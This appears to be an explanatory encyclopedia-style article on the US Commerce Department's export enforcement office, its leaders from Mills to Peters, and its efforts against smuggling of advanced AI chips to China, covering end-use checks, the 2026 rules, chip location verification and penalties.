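# US Assistant Secretaries of Commerce for Export Enforcement and AI chip smuggling

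## The office, its powers and who has led it

The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement is the US official in charge of investigating and punishing illegal exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The post is in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules for such exports and grants licences under them. Advanced AI chips have been subject to these controls since October 2022, so this office handles cases of chips smuggled to China. David Peters has held the post since October 2025.

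### Place in the department and powers

The President nominates the Assistant Secretary, and the Senate votes on the nomination. The Assistant Secretary reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who heads BIS and reports to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick. The current Under Secretary is Jeffrey Kessler, a former partner at the law firm WilmerHale. The Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45, as Caine reported in *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security*. The vote took place on 13 March 2025, according to Congress.wiki. In the first Trump administration, Kessler was Assistant Secretary for Enforcement and Compliance, a different post despite the similar title, which deals with unfairly priced imports.

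The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two main sides, Export Administration and Export Enforcement. Export Administration drafts the rules and decides on licence applications. The bureau's *BIS leadership and offices* lists three offices within Export Enforcement, which the Assistant Secretary leads. The Office of Export Enforcement employs the special agents. The Office of Enforcement Analysis studies public and classified information about foreign buyers and passes its findings to the officials who decide on licences. The Office of Antiboycott Compliance polices American companies that join foreign boycotts the United States does not support, and has little to do with chips.

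The special agents are sworn federal law enforcement officers who can make arrests, carry out search warrants, serve subpoenas, and detain or seize goods that are about to leave the country illegally. They work from nine field offices and 18 further posts inside other federal agencies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement leadership*. The force is small for a country that exports as much as the United States. It had just over 130 agents, at home and abroad, according to an official bureau biography from the first Trump administration.

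The agents cannot bring criminal cases. Federal prosecutors in the Justice Department decide whether to bring charges based on what the agents find. In the March 2026 smuggling case over servers made by the US company Super Micro, for example, BIS described its agents as co-lead investigators, but prosecutors in New York brought the charges. BIS can impose administrative penalties, meaning fines or a loss of export privileges, without a prosecutor.

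The Assistant Secretary also has their own power to issue temporary denial orders. Under the regulations, these orders can cut a person or company off from US exports for up to 180 days to prevent an "imminent violation" (Federal Register, 2026). BIS need only show that a violation is likely, even if it isn't about to happen. The Assistant Secretary can sign the order before the target has had any chance to reply, though the target may appeal to an administrative law judge afterwards.

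The Assistant Secretary can use this power while a criminal case is still awaiting trial, as in an order against Kirill Gordei, the head of a Florida freight company (Federal Register, 2025). BIS agents had evidence that Gordei used false papers to send a mass spectrometer, a laboratory instrument, through Türkiye to Moscow in August 2023. Prosecutors in Massachusetts indicted Gordei in April 2024 for conspiracy, smuggling and breach of export control law, and Gordei was then released to await trial. The agents thought the shipments were likely to continue, so in February 2025 the acting Assistant Secretary barred Gordei, the freight company and five foreign firms from any dealing in US exports.

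Such orders work best on people who need American suppliers or are within reach of American courts. BIS first issued one against the Russian carrier Ural Airlines in October 2022. The fourth renewal, in the Federal Register (2025), still listed flights that the airline had made into and within Russia on aircraft subject to US controls.

### What the law forbids

BIS gets its current powers from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 and sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most goods can leave the United States without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and a list of foreign parties, the Entity List, that may receive specified US goods only under licence. The rules still apply after the goods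 have left the country. A dealer in Malaysia who resells a controlled American chip to China needs a licence, just as an exporter in California would. Reselling without one is diversion, the offence at the centre of the AI chip cases.

In October 2022 BIS brought advanced AI chips under these rules by requiring a licence for any sale of them to China, whoever the buyer. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Alan Estevez, then Under Secretary, presented this as a shift from judging companies one at a time to controlling whole technologies by country. Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, designed slower versions that fell just outside the limits. In October 2023 BIS redrew the limits to cover those too, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Since 2025 the government has tightened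 some controls and loosened others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists among the bureau's achievements a restriction on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the Biden administration had let companies sell to China without a licence. Officials also announced that they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden measure that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS has never formally repealed that rule, and that the older licence requirements still apply, including to sales outside China to companies headquartered in China. The administration then approved exports to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, according to *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026). Chinese companies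 can therefore lawfully buy some advanced Nvidia chips if BIS grants a licence, but the approval left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and selling without a required licence remains illegal. In November 2026 the department issued another rule, aimed at what *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described as a gap in the controls.

### From Mills to Axelrod

| Period | Head of Export Enforcement | Standing |
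|---|---|---|
| February 2010 to January 2017 | David Mills | Confirmed |
| 2017 to 2021 | Acting officials, among them P. Lee Smith | Not confirmed |
| 28 December 2021 to January 2025 | Matthew Axelrod | Confirmed |
| In office on 6 February 2025 | Kevin Kurland | Acting |
| In office on 30 September 2025 | Ross Kennedy | Performing the duties |
| Since October 2025 | David Peters | Confirmed |

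Mills had experience in export licensing before he took office. In *Remarks of David W. Mills* (2010), his first speech to BIS's annual conference, he recalled starting out as a young lawyer at the bureau's predecessor in the 1980s. He later ran licensing at the Treasury office that administers economic sanctions. The Senate confirmed him on 11 February 2010, three weeks after the hearing where he gave the *Statement of David W. Mills* (2010).

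Mills's priorities predated export controls on AI chips. His official Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) biography lists the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, the diversion of civilian goods to unauthorised military uses, and supplies to terrorists and their state sponsors. Eric Hirschhorn, then Under Secretary, had set these priorities, and Mills explained them to trade lawyers in April 2011, as Diaz Trade Law recorded. Much of the rest of his term went to Export Control Reform, an Obama programme that moved many less sensitive military items from the State Department's control to that of BIS and so gave his agents more to police. Mills (2013), in *Remarks of David W. Mills*, called the reform a "watershed event".

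Of the cases from those years, the one against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, most resembles the later chip cases. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 on evidence that the company had planned to send American technology to Iran through front companies. The listing threatened ZTE's supply of American parts, which it could not easily replace, and BIS soon eased the restriction with a temporary licence while the company cooperated. ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 and paid nearly $900 million, according to Freifeld and Shepardson. Mills had left two months earlier with the rest of the Obama administration. The case required a prosecution as well as the listing, and although BIS alone could threaten or lift the listing, it needed the Justice Department to prosecute.

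President Trump took more than a year to choose a successor to Mills. The post had been empty since Mills left when Trump picked Jeffrey Nadaner, according to FreightWaves' *Trump selects Nadaner to serve as Assistant Secretary of Commerce*. Nadaner had been a Justice Department trial lawyer, a Pentagon official and an executive at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. In his April 2018 *Statement before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs*, he promised to enforce the controls "steadfastly", but he does not appear to have taken office. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions* lists Darryl Jackson, appointed in 2005, followed by Mills, but not Nadaner. A Bureau of Industry and Security management list from December 2020 lists P. Lee Smith as performing the Assistant Secretary's duties, but also lists Kevin Kurland, a career official, as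 Acting Assistant Secretary.

Matthew Axelrod was probably the first confirmed head of Export Enforcement in almost five years. The Senate approved him unanimously on 18 December 2021 and he started ten days later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine within two months, and the first AI chip controls followed in October 2022. Axelrod took a harder line on penalties and helped set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with the Justice Department. In December 2024, he told a lawyers' conference that the invasion had led BIS to expand its enforcement greatly, as reported in WorldECR's *Export control enforcement 'transformed' since Ukraine invasion, BIS says* (2024).

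### The acting heads of 2025

Axelrod left in January 2025, and the Senate did not confirm a replacement for about nine months. Kurland filled in first and signed the order against Gordei on 6 February. He had directed the Office of Enforcement Analysis for ten years, according to his Bureau of Industry and Security biography, and had then become the senior deputy in Export Enforcement.

By the autumn of 2025, Ross Kennedy, a senior adviser, had taken over the Assistant Secretary's duties. He signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's latest order against Ural Airlines, the *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges*, dated 30 September 2025. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, reported that Kennedy was new to the bureau, had founded an advisory firm called Fortis Analysis, and had joined to support the enforcement agents.

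The two orders do not show when Kennedy replaced Kurland, and the date matters somewhat. In June 2025 BIS agents visited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over possible chip diversion, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal inquiry, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The statement does not give the day of that handover. If it came soon after the visit, Export Enforcement had only an acting head, either Kurland or Kennedy, working under Kessler while Peters was still a nominee.

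### Peters before the Senate

The White House sent Peters's name to the Senate on 29 April 2025 without biographical information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Taps Nominee to Oversee BIS Export Enforcement*. At his hearing on 12 June, Peters said that after law school he had spent eight years in the Marine Corps, with combat service in Afghanistan, and had then become a federal prosecutor, first in Virginia and later in the Justice Department's fraud section. In *Prepared Statement of David Peters*, Peters (2025) told senators that he had personally investigated and prosecuted illegal exports of sensitive technology, as well as fraud and drug cartel cases. He also backed plans for more agents at home and more export control officers, the BIS officials posted abroad to check on foreign buyers.

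The hearing focused on the administration's recent agreement to let Saudi Arabia and the UAE buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether "robust safeguards" were needed to keep those chips from reaching China. Peters would not answer directly and said such rules were a matter for Export Administration, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Eyes Rigorous Enforcement of Export Controls* (2025). He gave much the same reply when Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about an intelligence assessment of G42, an Emirati AI company with ties to China.

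Warren asked again in writing and requested a clear yes or no. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025), Peters wrote that he shared her concern about illegal re-export, noted that ECRA already forbids it, and promised to enforce the law. He again left the safeguards to the other side of the bureau. But when asked whether the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC had broken US law by making advanced chips with American technology, he answered "Yes". Kessler had declined to say yes or no three months earlier.

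When the committee met on 23 July, Warren called Peters "woefully unprepared for this role", citing his failure to answer what she considered a basic question, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*. The committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 along party lines.

Peters was right that Export Administration writes the conditions for chip sales. But Warren had asked for his opinion, which he could have given without claiming the power to make the rules. The two offices' work also overlaps more than his answers implied, because his own analysts advise on licence applications and his officers abroad check whether a buyer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi still has the chips. BIS later wrote in its annual report that both Gulf agreements carried strong security conditions, and Peters's staff would be largely responsible for checking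 whether the buyers kept to them.

The full Senate confirmed Peters on 7 October 2025, in a 51 to 47 vote that also covered other Commerce nominees, including the department's general counsel, Manufacturing Dive reported. Some of the people who knew the work best left at about the same time. Dan Clutch, who had been acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, went to the machinery maker Caterpillar in August, and Kurland left in December after 28 years at the bureau, according to Freifeld and Shepardson. John Sonderman now holds Kurland's old position as Peters's principal deputy.

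## Finding chips that have been diverted

AI chips are hard to track once they leave the United States. Exporters declare the first sale, but a foreign buyer who illegally resells the servers to China does not report it. BIS therefore has to look for indirect signs of diversion and then send someone to check.

### What raises suspicion

The search starts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis, where specialists check shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for sales that look risky. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes this work in detail. The audit covered goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, not AI chips, but it describes the bureau's general process.

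Tips and reports from the companies that make or sell the chips can provide further leads. A buyer that did not exist two years ago, has never run a data centre and orders thousands of processors also deserves a closer look, because it may be a front rather than an honest start-up. Smugglers commonly buy through a company outside China that claims to want the servers for itself, then pass them on through intermediaries. The Super Micro indictment alleges such a scheme using companies in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance to help the industry prevent such diversion. The guidance also makes it harder for a seller to plead ignorance, because the EAR treat awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge of it.

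The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the Russia-related checks. Most did not know about or use the BIS document that defines high-risk transactions. One searched sales from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None of the eight carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The inspector general had reported similar problems in March 2020. BIS responded with written guides, but these only explained how to enter data. BIS now says it is working on automated tools and will introduce them as funding allows.

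AI servers are probably easier to search for than the ordinary electronics that Russia wants, since few companies make them and each one is expensive. But a sale to a front company looks much like a sale to a real one, so the specialists still need to find out who the buyer is.

### What a visit can establish

In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. They can do this before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence or after the goods arrive, but they nearly always do it afterwards. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, and only 54 took place before shipment.

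A specialist proposes the check, a supervisor approves it, and the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer usually makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the rules. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing goods. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or was not at its address.

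An officer visiting a data centre that has bought 500 servers can count them, compare their serial numbers with the exporter's invoice and ask to see customer contracts. If 200 are missing and the owner cannot explain why, the officer has good evidence of diversion. Finding all 500 shows only that they were in the building that day. The owner knew about the visit in advance and could ship them out the following week. Counting closed servers also does not show whether the chips are still inside or whether a company in China is using them over the internet. The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, for example, did not settle the questions about that company.

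Of the 676 Russia-related checks, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. In its reply to the auditors, BIS cited the nearly 20 percent that were not favorable as evidence that the checks work. These results show that officers find problems where specialists send them, but they can't be used to estimate how much diversion BIS misses, because the specialists did not choose the buyers at random.

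BIS also failed to follow up on some of the bad results. The auditors found that seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead attached. Specialists had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off an internal watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. BIS blamed the heavy workload at the height of the Russia sanctions. The auditors also examined 157 checks, including all the bad results, and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the bureau's case system. Only 25 of the 157 were favorable, so the proportion may not hold for checks in general, but investigators are most likely to need evidence from the bad ones.

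### The 60-day policy

A host government can stop BIS from making a check. On 7 October 2022, the day of the first AI chip controls, Matthew Axelrod set two 60-day deadlines for these cases, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains. If the host government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List, its list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Americans may still sell to a listed company, but under extra conditions. If BIS still cannot make the check 60 days after the listing, it starts the process of moving the company to the stricter Entity List. A committee from several departments decides whether to make that move.

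If BIS had asked to inspect a data centre on 2 March 2026, the first deadline would have passed on 1 May, and if BIS had listed the company as unverified that day, the second would have passed on 30 June. The company would therefore have had at least 120 days before it reached the Entity List, and longer if either listing took time.

A large smuggling operation could move thousands of chips in 120 days, and adding the buyer to the Entity List afterwards would not recover them. The Super Micro indictment alleges a conspiracy to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. As an illustration, if the shipments were spread evenly over two years and each eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, the total would be between 40,000 and 67,000 chips, or roughly 6,600 to 11,000 every 120 days.

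If BIS has evidence of a likely violation, the Assistant Secretary can issue a temporary denial order without waiting for the deadlines. The deadlines matter most when BIS has suspicions but little proof, which is often why it requests a check.

The policy seems to have got inspectors into some companies. BIS added 31 companies, including the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC, to the Unverified List on the day of Axelrod's memo, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022). For companies already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately and ended on 6 December. BIS later removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after confirming they were genuine, in the same round that it added dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*.

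The deadlines apply only when a government is to blame. If a company ignores the request, BIS can choose whether to list it, and in the Russia-related cases it rarely did. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS put none of the 29 unverified cases from fiscal year 2022 on the Unverified List, and only 8 of the 65 from fiscal year 2023. One company had not responded to the request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

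### Staff, money and the scale of smuggling

During the period the auditors studied, BIS had 11 export control officers in ten locations abroad, and two agents based in the United States travelled to countries the officers did not cover. It still had 11 officers abroad in 2025, according to congress.wiki's summary of a bill that would raise the number to at least 20. These officers made about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks carried out in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. That is nearly 150 checks per officer, or about three a week, for all controlled goods, not just chips.

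The total was also about a quarter higher than the yearly average for fiscal years 2022 and 2023, although BIS had no more officers abroad than before. The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush their visits. The worry is reasonable, but the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks.

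The auditors also complained that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. That figure is less useful because most American exports, such as farm goods, are of no interest to Export Enforcement. The share of AI chip shipments checked would be more informative, but the bureau's annual report does not include it.

Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee in February that Export Enforcement had received $87 million in fiscal year 2025, and that the President's budget for 2026 called for a 123 percent increase, which would be about $194 million if measured from the 2025 figure. Congress provided more money, some of it specifically for export control officers, but Peters still described resources as "spread thin". BIS had just over 130 special agents in the first Trump administration and says it is now hiring many more enforcement staff. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress,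 reported that the bureau as a whole had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, and recommended that Commerce start long-term workforce planning.

It is hard to say how much smuggling this staff has to deal with. One of the best-known estimates comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and their range is so wide that the median deserves little weight.

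The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment is the alleged value of one scheme. At the server prices assumed above, that scheme alone would equal about 30 to 50 percent of the median estimate for 2024. If prosecutors prove the case, the lowest figures in the range will look less plausible.

### The May 2026 guidance

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore or Malaysia. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS acted two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington.

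The dispute came from the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, which moved an existing licence requirement into a different part of the regulations. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, some companies wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS maintains that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023 and that the guidance therefore changed nothing. But Bloomberg reported that administration officials disagreed about whether they had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked buyers without a licence. Tech Times said the gap lasted nearly 18 months, although only about a year passed between the announcement and the guidance.

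If BIS is right, the past sales were illegal and it can still punish the sellers. But prosecutors would have trouble showing that a seller broke the law on purpose when government officials could not agree on what the law was.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS went further with an interim rule, which it released in mid-November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and made two changes that directly concern diversion.

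Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, on condition of monthly reports. A licence application lets BIS look into the buyer before the chips leave, when it can still stop the sale.

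The second change deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover this kind of cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

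BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work between sites that function as one. The rule does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

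John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raised doubts about the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the bureau's capacity to enforce the rule.

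Smugglers can get around a list of five countries by routing chips through a sixth. BIS can partly counter this, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and the department threatens import restrictions and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. But BIS would first have to notice the new route. American companies and some ordinary commercial uses are exempt. Other buyers in the five countries will have to wait for licences, and data centres everywhere will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

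The doubt about capacity is the most serious of the three. Renting out computing power leaves no shipment to trace, so an inspector needs to see customer accounts and ownership records. Even then, a Chinese customer can hide its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. The rule puts much of this work on suppliers and data centres, which know more about their customers than BIS does. But they also earn money from those customers, so BIS will still need people to check what they report.

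BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Export Enforcement will still have to enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", so Export Enforcement may also face arguments in court over past conduct. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

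### Checking where a chip is

Another approach is to use the chips to help show where they are. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to explore this. Three months later, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to try it in Malaysia, which Cotton called a high-risk transshipment point. Cotton suggested faster customs clearance for chips with such protections, which would give honest buyers a reason to accept them.

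One method estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only that chip could have produced. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection also causes delay. The method works only while the chip is online, and it cannot identify the person using it. Still, repeated checks could alert BIS within days that a group of servers had stopped responding, whereas an officer might not visit for a year.

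Nvidia has its own system, Fleet Intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had developed and deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. He did not say how many chips it covers or whether it has helped catch anyone, and he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". If Nvidia did warn BIS, BIS would still have to find the servers and prove who moved them.

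## Punishing violations: fines, prosecutions and the Strike Force

Once agents have evidence that goods went to a forbidden buyer, BIS can do anything from sending a letter to asking prosecutors to bring charges. The response depends largely on whether the evidence shows that the exporter knew what it was doing and whether American courts can reach the offender.

### The choices

| Measure | What officials must show | Who decides | Number in 2025 |
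|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Reason to believe a violation took place | BIS | 455 |
| Civil fine | A violation, usually without proof of intent | BIS | 10 |
| Temporary denial order | A likely imminent violation | Assistant Secretary | 13, mostly renewals |
| Denial order after a conviction | A conviction under certain federal laws | BIS | 29 |
| Entity List | A significant risk to national security or foreign policy | Committee of several departments | 142 additions |
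| Prosecution | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Justice Department | 65 convictions |

The figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* and its list of cases.

A fine is much easier to win than a conviction. In an ordinary civil case, BIS only has to show that a shipment broke the rules. An honest mistake may lower the fine but is not a defence. BIS can also bring a more serious civil charge of acting with knowledge of a violation. For a conviction, prosecutors have to convince a jury that the defendant broke the law wilfully. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

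Suppose a distributor in Singapore resells 50 AI servers to a company in China. If its staff never asked who the customer was, BIS would probably seek a fine. If their emails show that they relabelled the boxes to fool inspectors, prosecutors could bring charges. But if the distributor has no American assets and its owners never travel to the United States, it could ignore the fine or the charges. BIS and its partner departments could still put it on the Entity List, a step that doesn't require proof of a crime.

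Few cases end in a fine. BIS counted 53 "administrative enforcement actions" in fiscal year 2025, but 29 of them barred people from US exports after a court had convicted them, mostly for smuggling guns or ammunition. Another 13 were temporary denial orders, most of them renewals against Russian airlines. The other 11 were settlements, ten of which included a fine. None of the settlements concerned AI chips, and neither did any of the criminal convictions that BIS listed for the year, though courts had sealed two sentencings.

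BIS can also impose a denial order but suspend it, keeping the option to enforce it later. M&M Wireless had undervalued its exports and failed to keep records. BIS did not fine the company, but imposed a suspended three-year denial of its export privileges and required its staff to take compliance training. Losing those privileges could cost a company that depends on American parts far more than a fine.

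### Axelrod's changes

Axelrod thought the civil penalties were too weak to deter large companies. His changes began in June 2022 with charging letters, which set out BIS's accusations against a company. BIS had previously sent these letters privately, as JD Supra's *Enhanced Export Regulatory Enforcement* explains. The new rule let BIS publish them as soon as it issued them, so a company could no longer keep the accusations quiet while it negotiated.

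At the end of that month, Axelrod announced four more changes at the bureau's annual conference, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said would strengthen its civil enforcement. He raised fines for serious violations and offered companies in less serious cases a way to settle without paying. He also set up a fast track for companies reporting minor mistakes, so agents could focus on bigger cases. Finally, he stopped letting companies settle without admitting what they had done. JD Supra described this as a limit on such settlements, but according to WorldECR, Axelrod later said he had eliminated them.

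Shareholders or other governments may use an admission against the company. An admission also gives other exporters a clear account of what went wrong. Under the old settlements, a company could pay and still say it had broken no rules.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Actions See Record Penalties, Tougher Policies*, Axelrod announced in April 2023 that BIS would treat a company's decision not to report a serious violation it had found as a reason to raise the fine. A company that reported someone else's violation could earn a lower penalty if it later broke the rules itself. Companies often see rivals take orders they have turned down, so they can tell BIS about sales it would struggle to find in shipping records.

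The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote the disclosure policies into its regulations in September 2024, which makes them harder for a later Assistant Secretary to drop. The same rule removed a cap on the starting figure for fines in cases that BIS does not consider "egregious", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. BIS could therefore seek a large fine over a valuable shipment even if it did not consider the exporter's conduct egregious.

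Lawyers for exporters doubted that reporting a violation would still be worthwhile. Wiggin and Dana's *Changes to OEE Enforcement Policy and Voluntary Self Disclosure Calculus* (2022) predicted more criminal cases and more demands for evidence after a company disclosed a violation. The firm noted that some disclosures contain information that lawyer-client confidentiality would otherwise protect. Law360's *Disclosure Strategy After BIS Export Control Policy Update* (2022) added that even a settlement without a fine could commit a company to expensive compliance work, and advised companies to rethink how they decide whether to disclose.

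These objections have some force, since BIS depends on companies to report violations it would not otherwise find. The April 2023 memo partly addressed them by making it riskier for companies to stay silent. But a company that thinks BIS is unlikely to find a violation on its own still has a reason not to report it.

Critics in Congress thought Axelrod had done too little. In December 2024 the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, published *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a report on American chips found in Russian weapons. They concluded that BIS had acknowledged the need for larger fines without imposing them, and that it too rarely charged companies with "knowing" violations. They wanted BIS to bring that charge whenever a company ignored strong warning signs and a violation followed. The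 complaint about fines fits 2024, when BIS imposed only $10 million in civil penalties, but not 2023, when it imposed a record penalty on Seagate. Four of the 11 settlements in fiscal year 2025 included a charge of knowing violations.

### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

Axelrod also tried to involve prosecutors earlier. On 16 February 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to prosecute people who illegally supply advanced technology to countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. (WorldECR dates the launch a year too early.) Axelrod led it with Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division. It began with 14 US Attorneys' offices, the local branches of the federal prosecution service, in 12 metropolitan regions, working with agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations,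 according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*.

Three months later the two men announced their first five cases, none of which involved AI chips. Olsen said in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks* that two of the cases involved networks buying equipment for Russia's military and intelligence services, including aircraft braking technology and quantum cryptography. In two others, prosecutors accused former software engineers of stealing source code for self-driving cars and automated manufacturing to market it to Chinese competitors. In the fifth, they charged a Chinese national with trying to sell materials for weapons of mass destruction to Iran.

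In one of the Russian cases, prosecutors in Arizona indicted two Russian nationals living in Florida over aircraft parts sent to Russia. On the day of the announcement, Axelrod signed a temporary denial order against the pair, a Florida company, the Russian airline Smartavia and a freight company in the Maldives (Axelrod 2023, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*).

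In 2024, the Strike Force added three metropolitan areas and the Defense Department's criminal investigators, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* (2024). By the end of the year it had 17 local units and had brought 15 new cases in 12 months, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reported. Axelrod put the total number of criminal cases at 25 in December 2024, and the bureau put it at 26 a month later.

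Neither total includes a separate figure for AI chips. AI chips were probably a small part of the work at most, since the early cases involved other technologies and Axelrod's December highlights were mainly about Russian and Iranian buyers. He named advanced semiconductors among the technologies the Strike Force was meant to protect, but the smuggling prosecutions the government now promotes came after he left.

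It is unclear whether the Strike Force still operates. Neither David Peters's February 2026 testimony to Congress nor the bureau's latest annual report mentions it, though both describe joint work with the Justice Department. The new leadership may have closed the Strike Force or stopped using a name associated with the Biden administration. For chip cases, it matters more whether prosecutors and BIS agents are still assigned to work together, and the 2026 Super Micro case suggests that at least some are.

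### How large a fine can be

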